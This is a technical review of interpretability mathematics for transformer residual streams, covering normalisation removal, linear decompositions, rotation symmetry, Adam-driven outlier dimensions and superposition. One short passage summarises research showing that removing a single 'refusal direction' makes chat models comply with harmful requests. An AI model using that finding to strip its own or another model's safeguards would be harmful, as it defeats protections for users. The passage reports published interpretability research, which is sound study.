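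The best model without normalisation had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters, and does not expect commercial developers to accept that drop in performance.

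Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that keeps σ similar across positions. On OpenWebText, the losses were:

| Model | Extra training, LayerNorm kept | Extra training, LayerNorm removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
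| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer training did not close the gap. On The Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so a very small number of sequences caused the high average. After Baroni and colleagues removed sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the average fell to 2.40. The XL model therefore works without normalisation on text like its training data, but its loss can be extremely high on other text.

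Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling", but their experiments support a narrower claim, that GPT-2 has nearby weights that do almost as well without it. The original weights do rely on LayerNorm, since freezing every scale destroyed the model. Training also changed other properties, such as the length of the first token's vector in GPT-2 medium, which normally grows to about 3,600 but stayed between 300 and 500 in the version without LayerNorm.

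Confidence neurons show one way the original models use σ. These neurons, in the last MLP layer, have large output weights but raise or lower all the logits by nearly the same amount. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons can affect the prediction only by changing σ, which shrinks or stretches the differences between logits. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. This raised the loss in the original model but left it unchanged in the model without LayerNorm. That model was also overconfident, though the neurons' lack of effect may be only part of the reason.

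In models without LayerNorm, the gap between the two estimates of a head's direct effect fell from 49% to zero. The zero follows from algebra, since nothing non-linear remains between the last layer and the logits. A related shortcut, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping some activations from one run into another. It did not improve without LayerNorm, although many researchers had expected it to. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the transformer's other non-linear steps are responsible. Both removal studies cover only GPT-2, so it is unclear whether today's much larger models could lose their normalisation as easily.

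### Neurons and the streams they read

An MLP layer's output is an exact sum over its neurons. Write w_n for the weights with which neuron n reads the normalised stream u, and v_n for the vector it writes. Leaving out biases,

MLP(u) = Σ_n GELU(w_n · u) v_n

In GPT-2 small, the sum over an MLP layer's neurons has 3,072 terms, and each neuron can only add a multiple of its own fixed vector. In mixture-of-experts models, where a router picks a few MLPs for each token, the sum also includes the router's weights.

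Splitting the output by neuron does not split it by earlier component. With σ fixed, the neuron's input w_n · u is a sum of contributions from all earlier components, but the GELU of a sum is not the sum of the GELUs. Suppose one head contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. The neuron receives 0 and outputs 0. The first head changes the output by 1.95 if its contribution is added first but by only 0.05 if it is added second, and the architecture gives no reason to prefer either figure.

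In principle, training could make an MLP layer nearly linear by learning biases large enough to keep every neuron's input well above zero, where GELU has almost no effect. Mickus and colleagues tested whether this had happened in BERT. For each MLP layer, they fitted the best linear map from inputs to outputs on almost 900,000 word pieces from European Parliament proceedings. The maps left between 30% and 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They were evaluated on the same data used to fit them, which can only overstate how well they fit. The percentages may not hold for newer models, but they show that BERT's MLPs are not close to linear.

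Mickus and colleagues also mention an exact way around the obstacle. ReLU, a simpler function that sets negative numbers to zero, satisfies ReLU(v) = v + ReLU(−v), so its output is a linear term plus an offset. This is true for any weights, but it gives no new information about the neuron, because calculating the offset requires applying ReLU anyway.

### A linear map for one input

Decomposing an MLP layer exactly also requires fixing each neuron's multiplier. GELU(z) is z times a multiplier between 0 and 1 that depends on z, so if we hold the multiplier at its recorded value, the neuron's output is proportional to its input. If we also fix the attention weights and normalisation scales, the entire transformer becomes linear in its token embeddings, apart from constant terms from biases.

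Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for open-weight models including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, which have no biases in most of their layers. He used software that computes derivatives automatically and told it to treat the run-time quantities as constants. The result is a matrix J_i for each input token, called the detached Jacobian, such that

y = Σ_i J_i x_i

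where x_i are the token embeddings and y is the model's final vector. The reconstruction matched the real output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic.

This equation leaves out how a neuron's multiplier changes with its input. Swish, an activation function used in several of these models, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, the multiplier is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If the multiplier is held at 0.881 and the input changes to 1, the linear version gives 0.881 instead of the correct 0.731. It is wrong even for tiny changes around 2, where the output changes at a rate of 1.091 per unit of input, not 0.881. The ordinary derivative gives this rate correctly but does not reproduce the output, since 1.091 × 2 is 2.18.

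The word "locally" in Golden's title is misleading. He writes that the equation is nearly exact only at the input where he computed the matrices, and that the matrices are very different a short distance away. He recomputes them for every sequence, and adding a token changes even the matrix that applies to the first token. He argues that this matters less for language models than for image models, because a language model's real inputs are always tokens, never points between them. But researchers usually want an explanation that covers more than one prompt.

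A linear map can also trivially reproduce any system's output y for a single non-zero input x, because the matrix y xᵀ / |x|² turns x into y. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they are derived from the model's own operations. His claims about their contents are empirical. He finds that a few directions account for most of what each matrix does, and for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of those directions translate into tokens such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

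In a pilot test, he took a middle-layer matrix computed for the prompt "The Golden Gate" and blended its effect into runs on other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". Because the matrix came from a different input, the exact equation does not cover this use, and only the experiment supports it.

### Rotary positions and extra normalisation

Instead of adding position vectors to the stream, many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position. Write R_i for the rotation at position i. Two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between positions, so the score is

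s_ij = u_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K u_j / √d

where d is the head's width. In place of one QK matrix, the head has one for each distance. The OV matrix does not change.

Rotary positions also remove most of the freedom to choose axes inside a head. A change of axes now cancels out only if its matrix commutes with every rotation, so it can only rotate and scale each of the 32 coordinate pairs separately. This cuts the free parameters for queries and keys from 4,096 to 64. Each pair rotates at its own speed, so the choice of pairs is no longer arbitrary. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has no rotary positions in any layer, while other recent models use them only in layers that attend to nearby text.

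Some models also normalise queries and keys. Ignoring learned gains, this divides the score by the lengths of W_Q u_i and W_K u_j. Those lengths depend on each matrix separately, so the query and key matrices no longer act only through their product. With both lengths fixed, the score again comes from the QK matrix. If the layer has no biases, multiplying u_i by any positive number leaves its normalised query unchanged, so the stream's scale σ no longer affects the scores, which removes one of their dependences on the rest of the model.

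Some designs normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream. The stream is still a plain sum, but its terms are the normalised outputs. The sum over heads is then conditional on the normalisation scale, because one scale divides the outputs of all the heads in a layer. A head that writes a large vector therefore reduces the contributions of the others.

BERT and the original transformer instead normalise the stream after each addition. Mickus and colleagues give the exact form of the sum for this case. A layer's output f appears in the final vector as

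(g_λ ⊙ … ⊙ g_Λ) ⊙ f / (s_λ × … × s_Λ)

where g and s are the gains and scales of every normalisation from that layer's own (λ) to the last (Λ). In BERT base, an output from the first attention layer passes through 24 of them. The equation is exact for that input, but each scale depends on the stream that earlier layers built up.

### Several streams in place of one

*mHC*, a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, modifies hyper-connections, a 2024 design with parallel streams whose mixing matrices can amplify a signal without limit. When DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model with the 2024 design, the product of these matrices reached gains of about 3,000, and training became unstable. *mHC* requires the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. The released models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use this constrained version.

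The constraint restores part of the plain sum. Because each column adds up to one, mixing moves material between streams without changing their average x̄. Averaging the update rule over the streams therefore gives

next x̄ = x̄ + h F(input)

where F is the layer and h is the average of the weights with which it writes to the streams. The average is an ordinary residual stream, except that each layer's output has a multiplier that depends on the token. Suppose there are two streams and each layer swaps 10% of their contents. A vector written only to the first stream would be split about 55 to 45 after ten layers, yet its contribution to the average would not have changed.

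In practice the columns may not sum to exactly one. DeepSeek enforces the constraint by repeatedly rescaling rows and columns, and *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out that a finite number of rounds does not guarantee exactness. The average could therefore drift slightly from layer to layer.

How much a trained model mixes its streams is an empirical question. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and four streams. In layers 22 to 42, each stream mostly carries its own contents forward. Removing the mixing there raised perplexity by only 1.9%, compared with 41% for layers 0 to 21. Replacing each early mixing matrix with its average over a sample of web text raised perplexity by just 0.2%. On these measures, the mixing in the early layers behaves almost like a fixed weight, even though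 the architecture lets it vary with every token.

The same study found that a typical layer reads from and writes to about two of the four streams, and that the dominant stream changes with depth. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the two largest reading or writing weights for each token, perplexity rose by 12% to 14%, so the smaller weights still matter. Earlier work on much smaller hyper-connection models found that one stream dominated throughout, so neither pattern follows from the design.

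*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a wider residual stream with separate branches that don't mix. A branch changes only when a layer writes to it, so researchers can still break down what each layer reads by the layer that wrote it. The paper does this for a trained model, then subtracts the same measurement taken on an otherwise identical model with a normal stream, because nearby layers contribute most of what a layer reads in any residual network. After this correction, one branch mainly preserves the outputs of early layers over long distances, while the other three carry outputs between nearby layers.

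### Attention over earlier layers

The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI went further in *Attention Residuals* (2026). The team argues that as the plain sum grows, each layer's contribution becomes diluted. Their design gives each layer its own weighted average of everything before it. In the notation of *Depth Memory*, the input to layer l is

a_l = Σ_i α_(l,i) v_i

where v_0 is the embedding, v_i is the output of layer i, and a softmax makes the weights α positive and adds them up to one. Each layer has a learned query vector that it compares with the normalised earlier outputs, so the weights also differ from token to token. Raschka, in *attention residuals*, describes the reported improvements as consistent but modest.

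With the weights fixed, each layer's input is still a weighted sum of earlier outputs. But the layers no longer share a single running total, because each can weight those outputs differently. The direct connection between two components now includes a token-dependent factor α as well as the fixed matrices that make up its virtual weight.

This design preserves earlier outputs more strictly than GPT-2 does. It stores each output separately, so later layers can stop reading it but cannot alter it. In GPT-2, a later layer can cancel an earlier output by writing its negative into the stream. Separate storage takes memory, since the model must keep every full-size output (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026).

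A version that uses fewer computing resources groups layers into blocks and attends to the sum of each block's outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of eight layers, counting attention and mixture-of-experts layers separately. Within a block, layer outputs are still simply added, and a later output can still cancel an earlier one.

*Depth Memory* proposes a model that keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a separate memory. The stream is still an exact sum of layer outputs, but each layer reads the stream plus something retrieved from the memory, so the stream alone no longer determines what a layer does.

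### Which identities survive

The table shows which identities hold unconditionally in each design. "Exact" in the last column refers to scores computed from the vector the head receives, which may already have been normalised or blended.

| Design | Stream as a sum of layer outputs | Layer output as a sum over heads | Scores from one QK matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: normalised layer inputs | Exact | Exact | Exact |
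| Rotary positions | Exact | Exact | One matrix for each distance |
| Normalised queries and keys | Exact | Exact | Only with query and key lengths fixed |
| Normalised layer outputs | Exact for the normalised outputs | Only with the output scale fixed | Exact |
| BERT: normalised stream | Only with all later scales fixed | Exact | Exact |
| Hyper-connections, constrained or not | Only with reading, writing and mixing weights fixed | Exact | Exact |
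| Attention over all earlier outputs | Only with depth weights fixed, separately for each layer | Exact | Exact |
| Attention over blocks | Exact within a block; between blocks, only with depth weights fixed | Exact | Exact |

### Rounding

All these equations assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the results. In the 16-bit format float16, representable numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and so does adding 1 again, but adding the two ones together first gives a total of 2,050. So the order of the additions can change a sum, and a small contribution can be lost entirely when it is added to a large number in the stream.

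Golden's reconstruction error rose from about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic to about 10⁻³ in 16-bit. This suggests testing a decomposition that does not quite add up by repeating the calculation at higher precision. A rounding error should shrink by roughly the ratio of the two precisions, but a missing bias or a wrongly folded gain will leave the same discrepancy.

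## Directions in the residual stream: rotation symmetry, linear features and superposition

We can't tell from the identities so far what any one of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream means. Interpretability researchers mostly look for meaning in directions, which are fixed weightings of all 768 numbers. They rely on three principles: the stream has no special coordinate axes, models store concepts as directions, and a stream can hold more concepts than it has dimensions. Each principle combines an exact mathematical fact with a claim about what training does.

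### Rotating the stream

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream (the embeddings, the heads' output matrices and the second matrix of each MLP layer) by Q on the left, along with any output biases. We also multiply every matrix that reads from the stream (the query, key and value matrices, the first matrix of each MLP layer and the unembedding) by Qᵀ on the right. We assume for now that normalisation only divides the stream by its overall size s.

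The new network computes the same logits, as one pass through it shows:

- The stream starts as Qx instead of x.
- Rotation preserves length, so s does not change. Each reading matrix W now gives (W Qᵀ)(Q x)/s = W x/s, so all queries, keys, values and neuron inputs are the same as before.
- The layer therefore computes what it did before, and its writing matrix adds Q times the old output a.
- The stream becomes Qx + Qa = Q(x + a), so the next layer also starts from a rotated copy of the old stream. At the end, the unembedding cancels the last Q.

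*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states this result as a theorem. In GPT-2 small, the choice of Q has 294,528 degrees of freedom, and every choice gives different weights for the same function. Virtual weights are the same for every Q, because Qᵀ and Q cancel when a reading matrix multiplies a writing matrix, but the value of a single coordinate of the stream, such as the 308th, depends on Q.

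All layers must share one Q because the skip connection carries the stream forward unchanged, so it cannot rotate the stream from one layer's axes to the next layer's. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) make the same point about simpler residual networks in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*. Each layer can have its own change of axes if the layers are linear, but all layers must share the same change if each contains a non-linear function.

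GPT-2's LayerNorm complicates the proof in two ways. Its gains scale each axis separately, but they can be folded into the reading matrices. Its mean subtraction removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out one direction, and a rotation that moves it changes what LayerNorm subtracts. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by building the subtraction into every writing matrix. Each contribution to the stream then has a mean of zero, and LayerNorm only has to divide by the size. This rewriting does not change the model's output, and it makes the proof apply to GPT-2 exactly.

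This repair does not work for BERT, which normalises the stream itself. BERT's skip connection carries values already multiplied by the gains, and it has no matrix to absorb them. BERT's architecture therefore makes the stream's axes special unless all the gains happen to be equal.

The rotation symmetry has practical uses. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate a trained model's residual stream so that its coordinates are ordered by how much they vary, then delete those that vary least. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on a set of tasks. The rotation preserves the model's output whatever its weights are, but the deletion works only because the trained model's stream varies little along some directions. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to spread very large values over many coordinates, so that a model can run with 4-bit numbers.

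### Why trained models can still have special axes

The proof shows that every network has rotated copies with the same output. Researchers often express this symmetry by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis, that is, no set of coordinate axes with a special meaning. The proof doesn't establish that claim for trained models, because training produces only one of the copies, and that one could have its most important directions exactly on the axes.

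To conclude that no axis is special, we need two further premises. First, the random starting weights must favour no axis, which is true of the usual independent Gaussian weights. Second, rotating the starting weights must rotate every later step of training in the same way. Plain gradient descent meets this condition because the gradient rotates with the weights. Given both premises, a final network is exactly as likely as any of its rotated copies.

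Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, for which the second premise is false. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 1, Adam moves both equally, so the update is not parallel to the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the whole gradient lies along one of them, the update is parallel to the gradient. Two runs that start as the same function but use different axes therefore differ after one step.

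*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves this difference for products of two matrices. Squaring the entries of a vector and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first, so Adam's updates do not rotate with the weights. They do follow the weights when the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. The updates of Muon, a newer optimiser, follow the weights under any rotation. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, which leaves the function unchanged. Under Adam, the two models in each pair diverged at the first step, and their QK matrices ended 56% apart. This experiment rotated the axes inside heads, but the same argument applies to the residual stream.

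### Outlier dimensions

In trained models, a few coordinates of the stream behave very differently from the rest. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) searched BERT for coordinates where the learned gain and offset of the normalisation were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two, coordinates 308 and 381. Setting their gains and offsets to zero, 48 parameters in total, raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31.

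BERT depends on these coordinates but can learn to do without them. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both coordinates after fine-tuning BERT on eight language tasks, scores fell by between 8.6 and 44.1 points. Disabling them before fine-tuning, so the remaining weights could adjust, lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. BERT's architecture already makes its axes special, so outliers there don't conflict with any symmetry. Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, where the outliers do need an explanation.

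In *LLM.int8()* (2022), Tim Dettmers and colleagues studied outliers, which they defined as values of magnitude 6 or more, in larger GPT-type models. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 outliers per 2,048-token text, all in the same six coordinates. Setting the outlier coordinates (at most seven) to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while doing the same to seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%. The outliers seemed to spread to all layers suddenly between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, but the spread was smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of model size.

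If a large signal lay along a random direction, each of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates would hold about 1/28 (1/√768) of its magnitude. Concentration in six coordinates therefore means something in the architecture, the arithmetic or the training favours the axes.

### Tracing the special axes to the optimiser

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined the candidates in a 200-million-parameter model. They measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, while one along a single axis of GPT-2 small's residual stream would have about 766. The kurtosis of their model's residual stream vectors was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same vectors along randomly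 rotated axes.

They then replaced LayerNorm with a version that has one shared gain and no mean subtraction, so that nothing in the forward pass depended on the axes. The high kurtosis remained. They also rotated the trained model to test whether rounding favours the axes. The rotation changed the loss by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random starts.

They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, and it learned equally well. The stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used internally, in which the weights are also stored. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished, so the layers seem to build them up together along shared axes.

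Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam after ruling out other causes, because it scales each weight's update separately, but they did not train a model with any other optimiser. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared optimisers on small GPT-2 models. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also scales each weight's update separately) and about 3 with plain gradient descent. The model trained by gradient descent was also the worst at predicting text, so the outliers might have come from better training instead.

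Two experiments are evidence against that explanation. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, and kurtosis still stayed near 3, compared with over 100 for Adam. Kaul and colleagues kept Adam's way of scaling updates but applied it along randomly rotated axes. Together with a change to the attention softmax, this reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without hurting performance. Caples and Neuhaus call their result conclusive, which seems too strong for one tiny model, but the two studies together are strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis.

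At a larger scale, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with Muon instead of Adam. The model did not develop the usual outliers, but the training setup also reduced the normalisation to a single gain and added a learned projection to the embeddings, so the result does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers commonly keep Adam for the embedding and unembedding matrices when they use Muon, so other models trained with Muon may still have special axes. The paper's own method chooses rotated axes for each update, and the paper reports that it trains models about 1.3 times as fast as the standard form of Adam.

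Chance determines which coordinates become special. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of the open model Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seeds. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. This fits Singh's result, because an algorithm that is unaffected by reordering the coordinates treats every coordinate number the same way. In the version they followed most closely, the three coordinates that ended up largest had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000 of 143,000.

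McClendon and colleagues also measured what keeps the outliers large. Training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it up. For the weights behind the outliers, the raw gradient was about 0.0001, far below the 0.01 needed to offset the decay. But Adam divides the gradient by the square root of a running average of its squares, which enlarges a small, steady gradient. After this division, the push was above 0.01. Why some large coordinates last while others fade remains unexplained.

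### What the outliers do

The optimiser explains why the large values lie on axes, but those values may still be useful to the model. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 at the first token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) interprets such outliers as a way to control normalisation. If one coordinate is ten times as long as the rest of the stream, dividing by the total length makes the rest about ten times smaller than it would be without that coordinate. Removing normalisation reduced the outliers but made the models worse and their training less stable. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that in several modern models the outlier coordinates mostly help to predict frequent words, through their connection to the unembedding.

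Neither job requires the signal to lie along an axis, since a rotated copy of the model does both with the large value spread over every coordinate. So low kurtosis does not rule out an unusually large signal, which may point between the axes.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) claims that transformers of the same architecture trained from different seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. This does not follow from the rotation symmetry, which only guarantees that rotated copies of a model compute the same function. Models that behave alike need not be rotated copies of each other, so the claim depends on the paper's experiments, which go up to the 70-million-parameter Pythia. There the activations of different models matched after a rotation, but the weights did not.

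### Linear reading and linear features

Components read the residual stream through matrices. An MLP neuron's activation in GPT-2 small depends on the normalised stream u only through the number w_n · u, where w_n is the neuron's vector of input weights. Whatever the weights are, two normalised streams with the same value of w_n · u activate the neuron equally, however much they differ otherwise.

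The linear representation hypothesis adds that a model gives each concept its own direction, and that the stream's component along that direction represents how strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis does not follow from linear reading, because a layer can combine several linear readings non-linearly. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. No day has a direction to itself, because the seven days share two dimensions. A ReLU neuron that reads along Monday's direction and subtracts 0.7 still separates Monday from every other day. Its value before the ReLU is 0.3 for Monday and at most −0.08 for any other day, because the neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 with Monday.

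Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from interventions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found one direction in each of 13 open chat models that controlled whether the model declined a request. Removing it from the stream made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) later found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as cones of such directions. So a direction can be enough to change a behaviour without being the only place where the model represents it.

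The result of a test can also depend on how researchers define the concept. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on moves from the board game Othello and found that linear classifiers recovered the board's state poorly from the model's activations, while non-linear ones did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that linear classifiers work if each disc is labelled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. This result is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, but if researchers may redefine a concept until a linear classifier finds it, a single failed classifier is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

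### Circles, magnitudes and curves

The example of the days is based on work by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, who found circular arrangements of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. By intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that these models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. On the weekday circle, moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees. Their paper first appeared in 2024 as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and they later retitled it *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The change matters because a circle contradicts the claim that every concept has one direction but fits the looser claim that every concept has a small flat subspace.

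A stronger counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest ones stored tokens from different positions at different magnitudes, roughly as in

v_a + 0.1 v_b + 0.01 v_c

where v_a, v_b and v_c are vectors for the first three tokens. The vectors can all lie in the same subspace, so no linear map picks out the second token. The network has to identify the first token and subtract it before it can read the second. Larger networks learned linear arrangements instead. Transformers have less need for this solution because they keep a separate vector for every position, but the result shows that training does not always lead to linear storage.

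*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also describes curves in a recent language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses them to decide where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters since the last break as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line's width, which lets the model estimate how much room is left. Each head still reads and writes linearly. Describing the curve with single directions would split it into many separate features, one for each range of counts, and leave out their order along the curve.

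### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√768, about 0.036. Its mean absolute value is about 0.029, from the formula √(2/(768π)), which Jeong and colleagues use as their baseline for unrelated vectors.

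How many directions fit depends heavily on how much overlap we allow. In d dimensions, the chance that two random directions have a cosine larger than ε in size is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that at least exp(dε²/4) directions can have every pairwise cosine within ε:

| Largest cosine allowed | Directions guaranteed, 768 dimensions | Directions guaranteed, 4,096 dimensions |
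|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,200 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.3 | 32 million | 10⁴⁰ |

People often summarise this by saying that a stream has room for exponentially many features. In GPT-2 small that is true at a tolerance of 0.3, while at 0.1 the formula guarantees fewer directions than the 768 exactly orthogonal ones. (More than seven do fit, but this argument cannot show it.)

Algebra also sets a minimum overlap. For n directions in d dimensions, the average squared cosine over all pairs is at least

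(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

GPT-2 small has 50,257 unembedding vectors, one for each token, in 768 dimensions. Whatever the weights, the root-mean-square cosine similarity between pairs of distinct vectors cannot fall below 0.0358. For random directions it is 0.0361, so by this measure no arrangement could be noticeably better than a random one.

Small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. If k other features of strength 1 are active along random directions, they add an error of about √(k/768) to the reading of any one feature. For k = 50 the error is 0.26, which a model could tolerate when reading a feature of strength 1. For k = 768 it is 1, as large as the signal. So the spare room is useful only if few features are active at a time.

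### Superposition in trained networks

The superposition hypothesis is that trained models represent more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between the features. The standard demonstration is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues. Their model compresses a list of features x into a smaller vector h = Wx, then approximates the features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

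Suppose a model has one dimension to store two features, each active with probability p. If it stores only the first feature and always guesses the average for the second, its expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. It can instead store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and recover the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Recovery is exact unless both features are active, and the expected error is p²/3. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 4/7. If each feature is active 10% of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.031 to 0.003. The model could not separate the two features in this way without the ReLU.

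This calculation shows that superposition can reduce the error, and the experiments showed that training produces it. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the toy model stored only the two most important when the features were always active. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage, Hume and colleagues chose the toy model's features and their frequencies, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model.

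Vocabulary tokens are an exception because we know how many there are. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the unembedding vectors of several families of open models. They found that the models represent all tokens and that the average squared overlap between the vectors shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the width. Some of this had to be true, because with far more tokens than dimensions, the minimum average squared overlap is itself about one over the width. The empirical finding is that trained models stay fairly close to this minimum and represent even rare tokens, although the algebra would allow them to leave rare tokens out.

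The evidence is less direct for features that nobody can count in advance. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found neurons in the early layers of Pythia models that each respond to many unrelated word sequences, while small groups of them together identify a phrase such as "social security". Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. It extracted thousands of features from 512 neurons, and most of the features were easier to interpret than the neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying the method to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

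These dictionaries are consistent with the hypothesis but don't measure how many features a model has, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size. A larger dictionary may split a feature into several narrower ones, or divide a curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku into pieces. Sparse autoencoders also find interpretable-looking features in networks with random weights, so finding such features doesn't by itself show what a model learned in training.

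## Whether subspaces act as separate, low-interference channels

Interpretability researchers often describe the residual stream as a set of channels, where an early head writes to a few directions, a later head reads from them, and other components don't use them. Two parts of this description are already established. Each head of GPT-2 small writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional stream (an identity), and heads can use disjoint subspaces (a possibility claim). Both would still be true if every head in the trained model overlapped with every other, so the claim that trained heads use separate subspaces is an empirical one.

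### Counting dimensions

GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 9,216 write dimensions between them, but the residual stream has only 768, so at most 12 heads that use all 64 of theirs can be mutually orthogonal. A later component can also separate the heads' outputs exactly if their subspaces are linearly independent but not orthogonal. The limit is still 12, because 13 subspaces of 64 dimensions cannot be linearly independent in 768 dimensions. With 13 such heads, two different sets of outputs can add up to the same vector, and no later component can distinguish them.

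Counting also limits how little the heads can overlap on average. Write P_h for the projection onto head h's write subspace. Then tr(P_h P_g)/64 is the average share of a vector's squared length that falls inside head h's subspace when the vector lies in head g's. The trace of a squared matrix is smallest when its eigenvalues are all equal, so if every head uses all 64 dimensions,

Σ_h Σ_g tr(P_h P_g) ≥ 9,216² / 768 = 110,592

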